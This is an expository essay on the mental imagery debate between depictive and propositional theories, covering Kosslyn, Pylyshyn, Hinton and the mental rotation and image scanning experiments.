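A picture on paper would explain a good deal by itself, because a pencil can't move from one side of the paper to the other without crossing the space between, and its thickness limits how much detail a small drawing can hold. But nobody thinks mental images are physical drawings. If their space is only functional, the programmer decides how processes move through it and how many cells it has. Had people taken equally long to find the ears of large and small rabbits, the programmer could have given small images a finer grain, so the format would have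 been compatible with either result.

Kosslyn and colleagues admitted that they often adjusted the model to fit the data, and argued that people develop models this way at an early stage. They wanted critics to judge the model by whether it could accommodate new findings without undoing earlier decisions. For example, they had wrongly expected that moving one object in an image would take the same time whether the image contained four objects or six. People took longer with six. The group later distinguished operations on the entire buffer, such as zooming in, from operations on one region, such as making a single object grow. Picking out a region should be harder in a crowded image, so the revised model fits the result.

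The revision also makes a new prediction that zooming in on a scene should take the same time however many objects it contains, but imagining all the objects growing should take longer when there are more of them. Such predictions give the model some explanatory power. But they depend on the procedures as well as the array, so confirming them would support the combination of the two more than it would support the depictive format.

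Kosslyn and a co-author wrote in *Thinking Visually* that there had been enough debate to lay the "in principle" objections to rest and move on to the empirical issues. Sterelny's charge is hard to dismiss in this way, because he accepts that depiction makes sense and asks what it adds.

The philosopher Michael Tye took an intermediate position in his 1991 book *The Imagery Debate*. Thomas (1994), in a review of the same title, describes the book as an attempt to arbitrate between Kosslyn's camp and that of Pylyshyn and Geoffrey Hinton, and calls the result generally excellent. Tye proposed that an image is an array whose cells contain symbols. Each cell corresponds to a direction of view, and its symbols record features of the surface in that direction, such as its color, slant and distance. A description attached to the array specifies what the whole array represents.

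In Tye's array, neighboring cells in an image of a rabbit would represent neighboring parts of the animal, as Kosslyn thought. The symbols in each cell could record that one ear is nearer than the other, which a flat pattern of dots does not record directly. The attached description would identify the animal as a rabbit, which deals with Berkeley's problem. But the cells are neighbors only in functional space, so Tye's account also needs a separate reason to expect processes to move through them step by step.

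## The propositional view: Pylyshyn, Hinton and tacit knowledge

Tye attached a description to a picture-like array. Pylyshyn thought the description was enough without the array. In 1973 he argued that images behave unlike stored pictures, and in 1981 he explained the response-time data without appealing to a special medium.

### Living rooms and chessboards

Pylyshyn argued that a mental image comes already interpreted, whereas a picture has to be interpreted by whoever looks at it. People can call up an image directly from the words "my living room", and part of an image from words like "the light fixture in my dining room". If memory were a stack of photographs, they would have to go through the stack until they recognized the right one.

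He also thought that forgetting part of an image differs from damaging a picture. Tearing the corner off a photograph may remove half a lamp and one arm of a chair, but when people forget part of an image, they tend to lose something meaningful, such as the whole lamp. They may also remember which objects were in a room but not where they stood, whereas a blurred photograph shows roughly where things are but makes them hard to identify.

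Anderson replied with a deliberately crude model of how someone might remember a chess endgame. The memory consists of several small, overlapping pictures of parts of the board, linked to each other and to strings of words. Some squares are missing, and the black king is slightly out of place. The system can find a picture by following a link from a phrase. If it loses a picture, it loses a meaningful group of pieces, because perception divides the board into such groups before the system stores it. If a link records only that two groups are "beside" each other, the system can't recover which was on the left.

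This reply shows that Pylyshyn's arguments work only against a memory that contains nothing but pictures, which Kosslyn did not believe in either. But it is also a large concession. Anderson insisted that he had not smuggled in any propositions, yet a link labeled "beside" that joins two pictures has a clear predicate and clear arguments, which he himself suggested as the sign of a proposition. Nearly all of the explanation comes from the links, the labels and the division into groups, and very little comes from the dots inside each picture.

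### A common format for words and pictures

People can describe a mental image and can form one from a description. Pylyshyn concluded from this in 1973 that the mind must translate both words and pictures into a third, more abstract format.

Anderson objected that this leads to an infinite regress. If the mind needs a third code to translate pictures into words, it should need a fourth to translate pictures into the third, and so on. At some point the mind has to translate directly from one code into another, and if it can do that, it could translate directly between pictures and words. A common code might make translation more efficient, but Anderson said nobody had shown this.

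Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?* (1978), answered with an argument from economy. There is no limit to the number of scenes people can see or descriptions they can understand, so the mind can't store a list that pairs them. It has to analyze both into parts and match the parts. He thought the simplest account was that both analyses produce structures in one inner language, "mentalese". He added that people easily forget how they came to know something, which suggests that they don't store it in the format it arrived in.

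Whether a common code reduces the number of translators needed depends on how many other codes there are. Translating directly in both directions between every pair of *n* codes takes *n*(*n* − 1) translators, while a common code takes 2*n*. For words and pictures alone, direct translation takes two translators and a common code takes four. With five codes (say for language, sight, hearing, touch and movement), direct translation takes 20 and a common code takes ten. This count ignores how difficult each translation is, but it suggests that Pylyshyn's argument depends more on the other senses than on pictures and words. Even if there is a common code, the mind could also have pictures, just as Kosslyn's program has both propositions and an array.

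### Imagining as simulation

Pylyshyn's 1981 paper, also titled *The Imagery Debate*, tackled the response times, which had been the best evidence for the depictive side. Applied to scanning a mental image of a map, his argument goes like this:

1. An experimenter asks someone to focus on one place in the image and to report when they can "see" another.
2. The participant takes this as a request to simulate what it would be like to look at the real map.
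3. The participant knows that it takes longer to look across a greater distance.
4. The participant therefore lets more time pass before reporting a more distant place.

Scanning times could increase with distance on the map even if there were no distance inside the representation. The participant could remember two propositions, that the hut is three centimeters from the tree and that the hut is six centimeters from the well. Someone who imagined looking across the map from the hut at a steady speed would then take twice as long to reach the well as the tree.

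Pylyshyn calls the knowledge in step 3 tacit, because people often can't state it. He compares it to knowledge of grammar, which people reveal by noticing mistakes even if they can't give the rule.

Pylyshyn used the example of the Minute Waltz to explain why he thought such experiments prove so little. If someone imagines a performance of the piece in vivid detail, it ought to take about a minute. If it took ten seconds, Pylyshyn would say that they had not done what they were asked. So a result of one minute shows that they followed the instructions, not that music passes through an inner medium at a fixed speed.

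Tacit knowledge also makes Anderson's explanation of the small rabbits look less ad hoc. People know that they can see less detail on a small animal, so they have a reason to leave detail out when they simulate seeing one. The same explanation covers the cat's head and claws. It also covers the different result without imagery instructions, because people were not asked to simulate seeing a cat in that case.

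If images depend on what people believe, they should reproduce people's mistakes. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn describes unpublished studies by Ian Howard, who dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. People timed their attempts as if the rings fell at a constant speed and heavier rings fell faster. Falling objects actually accelerate, and their weight makes no difference. Pylyshyn expects people to make the same errors when they are timed imagining a falling ball. That result would be strong evidence against an imagery system with the laws of physics built in, but Kosslyn had claimed only that the medium is spatial.

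### Cognitive penetrability and the colored filters

To decide between these explanations, Pylyshyn needed to separate what people know from their functional architecture, the mind's fixed basic operations and media, which do not depend on what a person believes. He illustrates the difference with a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. Studying the wiring would not explain this pattern. It comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", because the box is sending English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for I, one stands for E and long-short-long-short stands for C. The same wiring would produce a different pattern if the box sent words in another language.

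Pylyshyn's test is cognitive penetrability. A process is cognitively penetrable if it changes in a rationally explicable way when the person's beliefs or goals change. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), he argued that the architecture must be impenetrable. Someone who thinks the building is on fire will probably do worse on any imagery task, but this doesn't count as cognitive penetration, because slower answers don't follow rationally from that belief.

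Suppose someone imagines a yellow filter overlapping a blue one and reports the color of the overlap. According to Pylyshyn, Kosslyn argued in 1981 that this color results from a property of imagery. Pylyshyn replies that people can make the overlap any color they like, so the format can't determine it. He thinks people rely on a memory of similar filters, or on tacit knowledge of how colors mix. Real yellow and blue filters let green light through where they overlap, although beams of yellow and blue light combine to make white. People who don't know how filters work generally give the wrong answer.

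To apply the test, an experimenter would explain how filters work to someone who had imagined the wrong color, then ask them to imagine the filters again. If the overlap turned green, the color would be penetrable and would reveal nothing about the architecture. If the color stayed the same even though the person understood the explanation, the architecture would be a more plausible explanation for it. Pylyshyn says he would expect the color to change, but he does not report an experiment.

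Kosslyn had some evidence against this account. Some people say they see a different color in their image from the one they predict without imagery. If the image only shows what they believe, the two should presumably match. Pylyshyn answers that people draw on different knowledge depending on how they are asked. If you imagine a person writing "759 + 356 =" on a blackboard and continuing, the next number you see may depend on whether you think you are supposed to do the sum. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a different use of knowledge can explain any mismatch between image and belief, experimenters need an independent way to find out what a person tacitly knows.

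In Pylyshyn's view, asking people isn't enough to reveal their tacit knowledge. Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan asked people to predict the results of imagery experiments, and the predictions were often wrong. Pylyshyn replied that this tested people's knowledge of psychology, whereas his explanation requires only that they know what things look like. For the same reason, he distinguishes tacit knowledge from demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what result the experimenter expects.

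### What the test can show

If an effect is penetrable, it is poor evidence for a depictive medium, but the medium may still exist, just as a canvas has edges even though a painter can put any color anywhere on it. Pylyshyn reported that the effect of distance on scanning disappeared when he changed the task. This would show that people don't have to scan step by step, but it would leave open whether they have an array.

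An impenetrable effect doesn't prove much by itself either. People sometimes keep a belief after someone tells them it is false. The effect may also come from a system other than imagery. For example, people who watch a moving object tend to remember its final position as farther forward than it was. Some psychologists attributed this to the architecture of imagery. But vision may be at least partly responsible, because there is evidence that people already see moving objects ahead of their real positions.

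The way people organize their knowledge can also produce a pattern that looks like a property of images. Most people learned the alphabet as a sequence, so they have to go through N, O and P to find the fourth letter after M, and they take longer to find letters further along. Pylyshyn explains mental paper folding in the same way. In an experiment by Roger Shepard and Christine Feng, people had to work out whether two arrows on a flat pattern would meet when it was folded, and they took longer when this required more folds. Pylyshyn suggests that people know what one fold does and have to apply that knowledge repeatedly.

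Pylyshyn's position on mental rotation seems to have shifted. The 1981 paper describes both scanning and rotation as penetrable. By 2002 he thought rotation was probably not penetrable and explained it by task demands and working memory limits, so even he did not treat tacit knowledge as a complete theory of imagery.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) made a similar complaint in a commentary on Pylyshyn's article. They said tacit knowledge explains the findings only partly, if at all, and that it was unclear what kind of theory Pylyshyn was advocating. Kosslyn and colleagues had already argued in 1979 that picture-like models predicted new results that their rivals only accommodated afterwards.

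In a commentary on that 1979 paper, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird pointed out that any adequate psychological theory could run on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that works on a string of symbols. In that sense a propositional theory can always explain the data, so no experiment could count against it. To be testable, the theory has to specify which descriptions people use and what difference those descriptions make.

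### Hinton's cube

Hinton (1979) did specify them in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*. He asked people to imagine a wire-frame cube sitting squarely on a table, then to tip it until it balanced on one corner with the diagonally opposite corner directly above. They held one fingertip about a foot above the table to mark the top corner and pointed to the remaining corners with the other hand.

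He tried this on more than twenty people, many of whom did research on vision, and only one got it right. Most assumed that there were four remaining corners and often placed them in a horizontal square halfway up. There are six, three of them a third of the way up and three two thirds of the way up, and together they form a zigzag ring. The heights can be worked out by giving each corner of the cube coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*, each equal to 0 or 1. A corner's height as a fraction of the total is then (*x* + *y* + *z*)/3.

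This is hard to explain if people rotate an array of points and then inspect the result. If the array were three-dimensional, rotating it would move all eight corners to the right places, and people could count them. A defender of arrays might answer that a cube is too complex to hold in mind during the rotation. Hinton found some support for this, because people did better with just three connected edges of the cube, although the rotation was the same. But many people find a whole upright cube easier to imagine than those three edges alone, so the difficulty can't depend only on the number of edges.

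Hinton proposes that an image contains a structural description, which divides an object into parts and records how they are related. People normally describe a cube as two squares joined by four parallel edges. A cube on its corner needs a different description, with three edges meeting at the top, three meeting at the bottom and six in the zigzag ring. People who pointed to four corners in a square may have relied on properties of the familiar description.

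The best evidence comes from the few people who found another way to do the task. They imagined the cube as two horizontal diamonds, one above the other, and tipped the whole thing backward. Some could then point to the approximate positions of all six corners, but they still did not realize that the corners formed a ring. It is unclear why people inspecting an array would find the corners but miss the ring.

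The choice of description also affects which changes people can imagine. The ring can be described as a flat triangle with three triangular flaps that point upward and outward, like a crown. Many people can easily imagine the flaps folding down to make an upside-down crown. When the ring is described as a tilted rectangle with a flap on each long side, the same movement is extremely hard to imagine. In the first description, a single number could record the angle of all three flaps, so only that number would have to change. In the second, the angles of all three parts change, and so do the shapes of two of them.

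Hinton's demonstrations were informal, and he allowed that images might also include a representation of how things look from a particular viewpoint. His demonstrations are good evidence that descriptions are an essential part of images, but they don't show that images contain nothing else. Kosslyn could reply that his array fades quickly and that his program also stores objects as parts.

Hinton's use of numbers also answers an objection from the depictive side, that a description can't explain gradual change because it could jump straight from one orientation to another. A digital computer could make that jump, but in an analog computer, where feedback loops hold each value in place, an angle has to pass through the values in between.

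## Mental rotation: what the straight line between angle and time shows

The best-known evidence that people change their mental images gradually comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Shepard and Metzler timed people as they decided whether two drawings of block figures showed the same object. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the two objects.

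### The block figures

Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face, forming an arm with three right-angled bends. Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of drawings over eight to ten one-hour sessions. They pulled a right-hand lever if the drawings showed the same object and a left-hand lever if they didn't. In half the pairs, the objects were mirror images, like left and right gloves, so nobody could answer just by spotting a feature that only one object had.

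The objects in the matching pairs differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In half of these pairs, the rotation was in the picture plane, so one drawing was a copy of the other turned on the page. In the other half, the object was rotated in depth about a vertical axis, which changes the shape of the drawing.

People made errors on only 3.2% of trials. When they correctly recognized a match, they took about 1 second at 0 degrees and between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. A straight line describes such times:

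response time = *a* + *b* × angle

Here *a* is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the angle, such as pulling the lever, and *b* is the extra time for each degree. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rotation speed at roughly 60 degrees per second, which makes *b* about 1/60 of a second. If *a* is 1 second, a pair 90 degrees apart should take 1 + 90/60 = 2.5 seconds.

This prediction is slightly low. Ninety degrees was the average angle in the experiment, so 2.5 seconds should also be the average time for all matching pairs. But Shepard and Metzler report that people averaged 3.8 seconds on the mirror-image pairs, nearly a second longer than on the matching ones, which puts the matching average at about 2.9 seconds. The speed was therefore probably closer to 50 degrees per second. The line was still very straight. Shepard and Metzler tested each person's times separately for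 the two kinds of rotation and found no significant bend in any of the 16 cases.

Shepard and Metzler gave one estimate of speed for rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth because the two lines had very similar slopes and intercepts. If people had been turning something like a flat drawing, rotation in depth should have been harder. They seem instead to have rotated a representation of a three-dimensional object, which is hard to do with a flat grid like the one in Kosslyn's program. However, Niall (1997), in *'Mental rotation', pictured rotation, and tandem rotation in depth*, argued that the two kinds of rotation are qualitatively different, and offered a counterexample to the claim that the angle in depth predicts response time.

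All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could only do this up to a certain speed. Knowing the axis and direction in advance made people at most 20% faster, so planning the rotation seems to have taken little of the time.

### Letters, seen and felt

In *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed people a single letter or digit and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. To answer, people had to compare it with their memory of the character. They took about 500 milliseconds when the character was upright and 1,000 when it was upside down.

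This time the line was curved, because small tilts hardly slowed people down. This is probably because people often see slightly tilted letters and can recognize them without turning them all the way back. Suppose someone rotates letters at 360 degrees per second and can judge any letter within 30 degrees of upright. A tilt of 20 degrees then adds no time, a tilt of 60 degrees adds 83 milliseconds, and a tilt of 180 degrees adds 417. If the limit varies from trial to trial, the average times form a smooth curve.

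Two later experiments support this explanation. Koriat and Norman (1985), in *Mental rotation and visual familiarity*, found the curve only for normal letters. The line was largely straight for mirror-image letters, which people rarely see. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, found the curve for letters that still look upright across a wide range of tilts, but not for letters that look upright across only a narrow range.

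Cooper and Shepard also told some people in advance which character would appear and at what angle. With a second to prepare, they answered in about 400 milliseconds whatever the angle. Knowing only the angle did not remove the need to rotate, as Koriat and Norman (1988) point out. This suggests people were rotating an image of a particular character. If they had been tilting their whole frame of reference, knowing the angle should have been enough.

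People can also do the task by touch, even if they have been blind from birth. Carpenter and Eisenberg (1978), in *Mental rotation and the frame of reference in blind and sighted individuals*, tested 12 students at a school for the blind. Five had no visual experience, and the other seven had very little. They felt a letter P or F fixed to a board at one of six orientations, and said whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took 690 milliseconds longer when the letter was upside down than when it was upright, and their times rose with the angle almost in a straight line. The five with no visual experience did no differently from the rest.

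Marmor and Zaback had already reported similar results in 1976, using nonsense shapes. People blind from birth rotated the shapes more slowly than people who had lost their sight at about 15, who in turn were slower than sighted people wearing blindfolds. A later experiment with eight blind people, *Spatial Representation and Haptic Mental Rotation* (1997), was inconclusive.

The blind students' times formed a straight line, while those of blindfolded sighted people formed a curve. Sighted people's practice at reading tilted print could explain the difference, but so could the position of their hands. Carpenter and Eisenberg found that when sighted people reached for the letter with the forearm turned 60 degrees, the whole pattern of times shifted by 60 degrees, so they were judging "upright" partly by the position of the hand. If the hand moved around between trials, that alone could produce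 a curve.

Mental rotation evidently doesn't need a visual representation, if that means one with visual properties such as color and brightness. Carpenter and Eisenberg concluded that it needs only a spatial representation, which records where an object's parts are. That representation could still be an array, but it would be hard to call it a visual one. Mental rotation may not need a conscious image either, since at least one person who reports having none also takes longer at larger angles.

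The experiment also limits what tacit knowledge can explain. The instructions to the blind students never mentioned rotation, so the students weren't asked to simulate one and could find the answer however they liked. Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011) note that Pylyshyn had another account of rotation, in which people work through the figures piece by piece.

### Catching a rotation partway

A straight line means that going from 0 to 120 degrees takes as long as going from 0 to 60 and then from 60 to 120. We would expect this if the mind passes through a state corresponding to 60 degrees on the way, but it is indirect evidence. A process that needed more checks at larger angles could produce the same line without being in such a state.

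Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, tested for the intermediate states directly. She recruited six people whose rotation speeds she had measured in an earlier experiment with the same irregular polygons. On each trial:

1. The participant saw the outline of a polygon for two seconds in a familiar orientation.
2. The outline disappeared, and the participant began to imagine it rotating clockwise in an empty circle.
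3. After a delay, a test shape appeared in the circle, and the participant judged as quickly as possible whether it was the original polygon or its mirror image.

Cooper based the delay on each person's own rotation speed. At the group's earlier average of 1.74 milliseconds per degree, an image should reach 120 degrees after about 209 milliseconds. On some trials the test shape appeared at the angle the image should have reached, and on others it was 60, 120 or 180 degrees away from it.

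When the test shape was at the angle where the image should have been, average response times varied by only 32 milliseconds across orientations. When it was at another angle, response times rose along a straight line, 535 + 1.59 × *d* milliseconds, where *d* is the distance in degrees from the expected angle.

These results are hard to explain without intermediate states. If people had kept the polygon in its starting position and jumped to the final one at the last moment, a test shape shown at 60 degrees, just when the image should have been passing that angle, would have been 60 degrees away from their image. They should have taken about 630 milliseconds to respond, but they took little more than 520. They also could not have been relying on a feature that looks the same at any angle, because the unexpected test shapes would have been just as easy.

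Cooper also showed the polygons at six orientations the participants had never seen, halfway between the usual ones. They responded as fast to these as to the familiar ones, so they weren't just recalling a series of views.

The experiment had only six participants, all experienced, and Cooper acknowledged that the rotation could proceed in steps of up to 30 degrees. Her claim about the states themselves was also fairly modest. She described each as a readiness to respond to a particular shape at a particular angle, and said the internal representation need not have the same structure as the shape. Because she had asked people to imagine a rotation, Pylyshyn could say that they were using what they knew about turning objects to repeatedly work out how the polygon would look. But the results they worked out would still pass through the intermediate angles.

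### Whole images or parts

The psychologist Fred Attneave wrote in 1974 that he had no idea how anyone could explain the rotation results without "an analogue representational medium". In *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, Pylyshyn (1979) tested one version of this idea, that people rotate the entire image in a single basic operation and then compare the result with the other figure. If they do, a difficult comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle, raising *a* and leaving *b* unchanged.

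In his clearest experiment, people saw a six-line figure next to three lines at another angle, and judged whether the three lines were part of the figure. The lines of a "good" part belonged together visually, while those of a "bad" part were more closely related to the rest of the figure. People's response times implied a rotation speed of 121 degrees per second for good parts and 54 for bad ones. At 105 degrees, the largest rotation he used, a bad part therefore took about 1.1 seconds longer than a good one, on top of any difference at 0 degrees.

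Only four people took part, but the difference was large and all four showed the same pattern. In an earlier experiment with 13 people, speed had also depended on the part for three of the four figures. Speed depended on the figure as well. People were slowest with a triangular figure, perhaps because it looked so much like its own mirror image, although Pylyshyn had expected it to be one of the easiest.

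Speeds differ still more between experiments:

| Task | Degrees per second |
|---|---|
| Six-line figures, bad part (Pylyshyn) | 54 |
| Block figures (Shepard and Metzler) | about 60 |
| Six-line figures, good part (Pylyshyn) | 121 |
| Letters by touch, blind students (Carpenter and Eisenberg) | 261 |
| Letters and digits by sight (Cooper and Shepard) | 360 |
| Polygons at unexpected angles (Cooper) | 629 |

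*The last three speeds are calculations from the reported increases in response time.*

A difference in rotation speed between objects is weaker evidence against whole-image rotation than a difference between comparisons, because a basic operation might conceivably run more slowly on some objects. But in the six-line experiment, people had to rotate the same figures whether the parts being compared were good or bad.

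A defender of whole-image rotation could reply that people sometimes lose track during a difficult comparison and rotate the image again. Each repetition would add more time at larger angles, so *b* would increase. To explain the entire difference, people would need to make about 2.2 rotations for a bad part for every one for a good part. This is conceivable, since five participants in the earlier experiment said they had sometimes gone back over the figure in pieces or repeated the rotation. Because people may repeat rotations, *b* can't be read directly as the speed of a single turn.

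Eye movements also suggest that people rotate even the original block figures part by part. Just and Carpenter (1976), in *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology*, recorded where people looked during Shepard and Metzler's task. People first searched for matching segments of the two objects. They then looked back and forth between these segments, making one more switch and taking about 800 milliseconds longer for each extra 50 degrees between the objects' orientations. Finally, they checked whether the same rotation would line up the rest of the object. The rate is about 63 degrees per second, close to Shepard and Metzler's estimate.

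Just and Carpenter concluded that people rotate in steps of about 50 degrees and check the result after each one. Their conclusion assumes that people look at whatever they are mentally working on. The steps are also too large to fit Cooper's results, but her participants were rotating flat shapes they knew well. A check every 50 degrees also doesn't rule out smaller movements in between. Shepard and Metzler's participants had described something similar for the mirror-image pairs. They said they turned one end of an object into line with the matching end of the other, then found that the far ends didn't match.

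The straight line may not hold for everyone. *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking* reports that in a large sample of students, response times rose between 20 and 60 degrees but leveled off at 120 to 160 degrees. The number of times the students looked from one object to the other followed the same pattern, which suggests they used a different method for large angles.

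Cooper and Podgorny, however, found in 1976 that people rotated polygons with 24 corners as fast as polygons with six. Pylyshyn replied that Cooper and Podgorny had probably made all the comparisons equally hard, because they had chosen wrong answers that were equally similar to the right one at every level of complexity. Xu and Franconeri (2015) still describe the evidence as divided, with some results suggesting that people can rotate a detailed image as a whole and others that they rotate it piece by piece.

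### Practice and flat lines

People get faster at mental rotation with practice, and sometimes the angle stops affecting their speed. In *Effects of form rotation on the speed of classification* (1973), people compared rotated forms with ones they had memorized, and the effect of rotation disappeared after practice. The paper's explanation is that they had switched to using features that stay the same at any angle. For example, someone might notice that a polygon has a deep notch just clockwise of its longest side. In the mirror image the notch is counterclockwise, so they can tell the two apart without rotating either.

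The possibility of such shortcuts suggests that rotation is only one of several ways people recognize shapes. Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, discuss Marr and Nishihara's proposal that people store each shape as a structural description relative to the object's own axes, which stays the same whatever the object's orientation. If people always had such a description and could use it to tell a shape from its mirror image, the angle should never have affected how long they took.

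A flat line is ambiguous by itself, however. Cooper and Shepard's participants also produced one when they knew the character and its angle in advance, presumably because they had finished rotating before the character appeared. People's accounts of their method don't settle the question either. Two of the blind students said they had looked for features and had not moved the letter, but their times rose with the angle just as the others' did.

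### Three claims about rotation

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three claims: that the process passes through intermediate states, that it is analog, and that the representation is depictive. The evidence for intermediate states is good, at least for practiced people rotating flat shapes. It comes mainly from Cooper's test shapes, and it is compatible with a process that moves in fairly coarse steps.

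Whether mental rotation is analog depends on what "analog" means. Cooper used it for a process whose states correspond one to one with the stages of a real rotation, which adds almost nothing to the claim about intermediate states. Pylyshyn used it for an operation in the functional architecture, which the brain carries out directly rather than through smaller mental steps. In his sense, the difference between good and bad parts is fairly strong evidence against a single analog rotation of the whole image, though he accepted that people might still rotate the parts by an analog process. Others use "analog" to mean "continuous", and Cooper thought no experiment could yet distinguish a continuous rotation from one in small steps.

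None of these results shows that the representation is depictive. Take a description of the letter F that gives each line a direction in degrees:

```
STEM: direction 90
TOP-BAR: direction 0
MIDDLE-BAR: direction 0
```

A process could rotate the letter through 120 degrees by adding 10 to each number, 12 times over. Its running time would increase linearly with the angle, and if someone interrupted it halfway, it would hold a description of an F at 60 degrees, ready to compare with a test shape. (Anderson worked out a propositional model of letter rotation in more detail.) If the process updated the lines one after another, complicated figures would rotate more slowly. If it stored the bars' directions relative to the stem, it would change only one number at each step, and complexity would not affect its speed.

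An array doesn't explain the straight line any better than a description does. Kosslyn's program could add 120 degrees to every stored angle at once and draw the result. To make the time depend on the angle, the programmer has to decide that images turn in small steps, and could make the same decision for the description of the F.

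## Image scanning and the influence of expectations

In image scanning experiments, people form an image, focus on one place in it and then shift their attention to another. The time they take increases linearly with the distance between the two places, much as it increased linearly with angle in the rotation experiments. Pylyshyn calls this probably the most cited result in the research inspired by the picture theory. It is also heavily disputed, because in the best-known version the experimenters asked people to imagine something traveling across the image and to press a button when it arrived. People may have taken longer over longer distances because they know that longer journeys take more time, or because they guessed what the experimenters hoped to find.

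Kosslyn ran his first scanning experiment in 1973, using drawings of long objects such as a speedboat. People starting from the boat's motor took longer to reach a distant part, such as the anchor, than a closer one, such as the porthole. But they also passed more parts on the way to the anchor, so someone working through a list of parts from one end of the boat to the other would have shown the same pattern. In 1975 the psychologist G. Lea reported results that favored the list explanation. His participants used imagery to learn a ring of objects, then had to name, say, the third object along from a starting point. Their times depended on how many objects they passed, not the distance.

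Kosslyn and colleagues used an experiment with letters to separate the effect of distance from that of the number of objects scanned. Twelve students studied three letters spaced along a line about 20 centimeters long, then covered the page and focused on one end of their image. When they heard the name of a letter, they "looked" at it and pressed a button to show whether it was uppercase or lowercase. The letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimeters from the starting point, with zero, one or two other letters in between. Responses took longer when the distance was greater and when there were more letters in between, and neither effect depended on the other. Even with no letters in between, people took longer to reach a more distant letter, which would not be expected if they were using a list that recorded only the order of the letters.

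However, two of the students noticed the effect of distance while doing the task, and Kosslyn wanted an experiment whose results would be harder to guess or fake.

### The island map

The new experiment used a map of an imaginary island with seven locations: a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, some sand and some grass. Seven locations make 21 pairs, and each pair was at least half a centimeter farther apart than the next closest pair. Eleven students learned the map by drawing it from memory until they had every location within 0.64 centimeters of its true position. This took them between two and five drawings. Each trial then went like this:

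1. The student heard the name of a location, pictured the whole map and focused on that location.
2. A few seconds later, the student heard a second word. Half the time it named another location, and half the time it named something plausible that was not on the map, such as a bench.
3. If the second location was on the map, the student imagined a little black speck flying to it in a straight line, as fast as possible without disappearing, and pressed a button when it arrived.
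4. If it was not on the map, the student pressed a different button.

Average times rose almost linearly with distance on the map, with a correlation of 0.97. The students made errors on only 1.3% of trials. Several said they had slowed down over the shortest distances because four of the locations were crowded into one corner, but their times did not show this.

A correlation of 0.97 between distance and scanning time suggests that images preserve exact distances, but the correlation would have been about the same if times had gone up in four equal steps over the range of distances. A network of propositions could produce such steps if places that are farther apart have more links between them. The network would have to match the map rather closely, but a theorist could add links to mark off the longer distances.

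Kosslyn's group had a control condition for this. Eleven other students learned the same map and focused on the first location, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second one was on the map. They were faster than the students who scanned, and the correlation between time and distance was just 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues argued that if people had been searching a network, distance should have slowed this group too. This is only partly convincing, because the control group could answer from a list of seven names without working out where the two places were in relation to each other. The result does show that focusing on one part of an image doesn't automatically make distant parts slower to retrieve.

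Another group of students zoomed in on the first location until the rest of the island no longer fitted in the image. Nobody mentioned a speck or scanning to them. They only had to be sure they could "see" the second location before they answered. Their times still rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.89. Kosslyn and his colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that parts of an image can remain just out of view. But zooming in should also have stretched the distances, making this group slower than the one that imagined a speck, and the difference (1.69 seconds against 1.43) was not statistically significant.

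One experiment tested the effect of size directly by asking 16 students to imagine simple faces at full size, at half size, or so large that only the mouth was in view. The students focused on the mouth and then "glanced" up at the eyes to check whether they were light or dark. They took longer when the imagined face was larger. This result is hard to explain by saying that people simply store nearby things together, because the students heard which size to imagine only after they had covered the drawing.

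However, the amount of extra time did not match the prediction. At half size, each additional 2.54 centimeters between mouth and eyes on the drawing added 109 milliseconds when the answer was yes. A full-size image is twice as long, so the same step should have added about 218 milliseconds, but it added clearly less. The predictions fitted only after Kosslyn and colleagues assumed people compromised between halving the length of the face and halving its area. When the answer was no, distance did not matter more for larger faces. The experiment therefore supports a general effect of size better than a constant scanning speed across a stretched array.

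Many people report that they can scan all the way round the four walls of an imagined room. This is puzzling if scanning moves attention across a fixed display, because attention should reach the edge. Kosslyn's program avoids the problem by sliding the image across the buffer, where it can add new material at the edge.

### Journeys that take no time

If Pylyshyn is right that people who scan an imagined map are simulating looking across a real one, distance should not affect how long they take when they simulate something that involves no movement from one place to another.

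Zenon Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon mounted a real map on a board with a light at each location. Participants switched the lights on and off themselves, and whenever one light came on, another went off at the same moment. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the second light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights.

Critics objected that the result was obvious because nobody had asked participants to scan. Pylyshyn agreed and said that this was his point. People can imagine hopping from place to place, or scanning quickly, slowly or in circles, so he saw no reason to think the time they take reveals how the mind is built. Still, the experiment is compatible with Kosslyn's model, which can replace one image with another without scanning across the space between locations.

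Pylyshyn's other experiment is more interesting because people had to use spatial information about both places. They focused on one location, heard the name of a second, and gave the direction from the second back to the first as if on a clock face. Someone who focused on a tower and then heard "tree" might answer that the tower was at two o'clock from the tree. Distance again had no effect, which shows that people can work out a spatial relation between two places without taking longer when the places are farther apart.

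This result doesn't show that Pylyshyn's subjects were using an image, though. He asked them to consult one, but they could have remembered some directions as facts. Slow tasks can also hide small effects. Kosslyn and colleagues had made this complaint about Lea's experiment, where some average times were as long as eight seconds and an effect of a few hundred milliseconds could easily go unnoticed. Pylyshyn's task might have the same problem if clock directions take long to work out.

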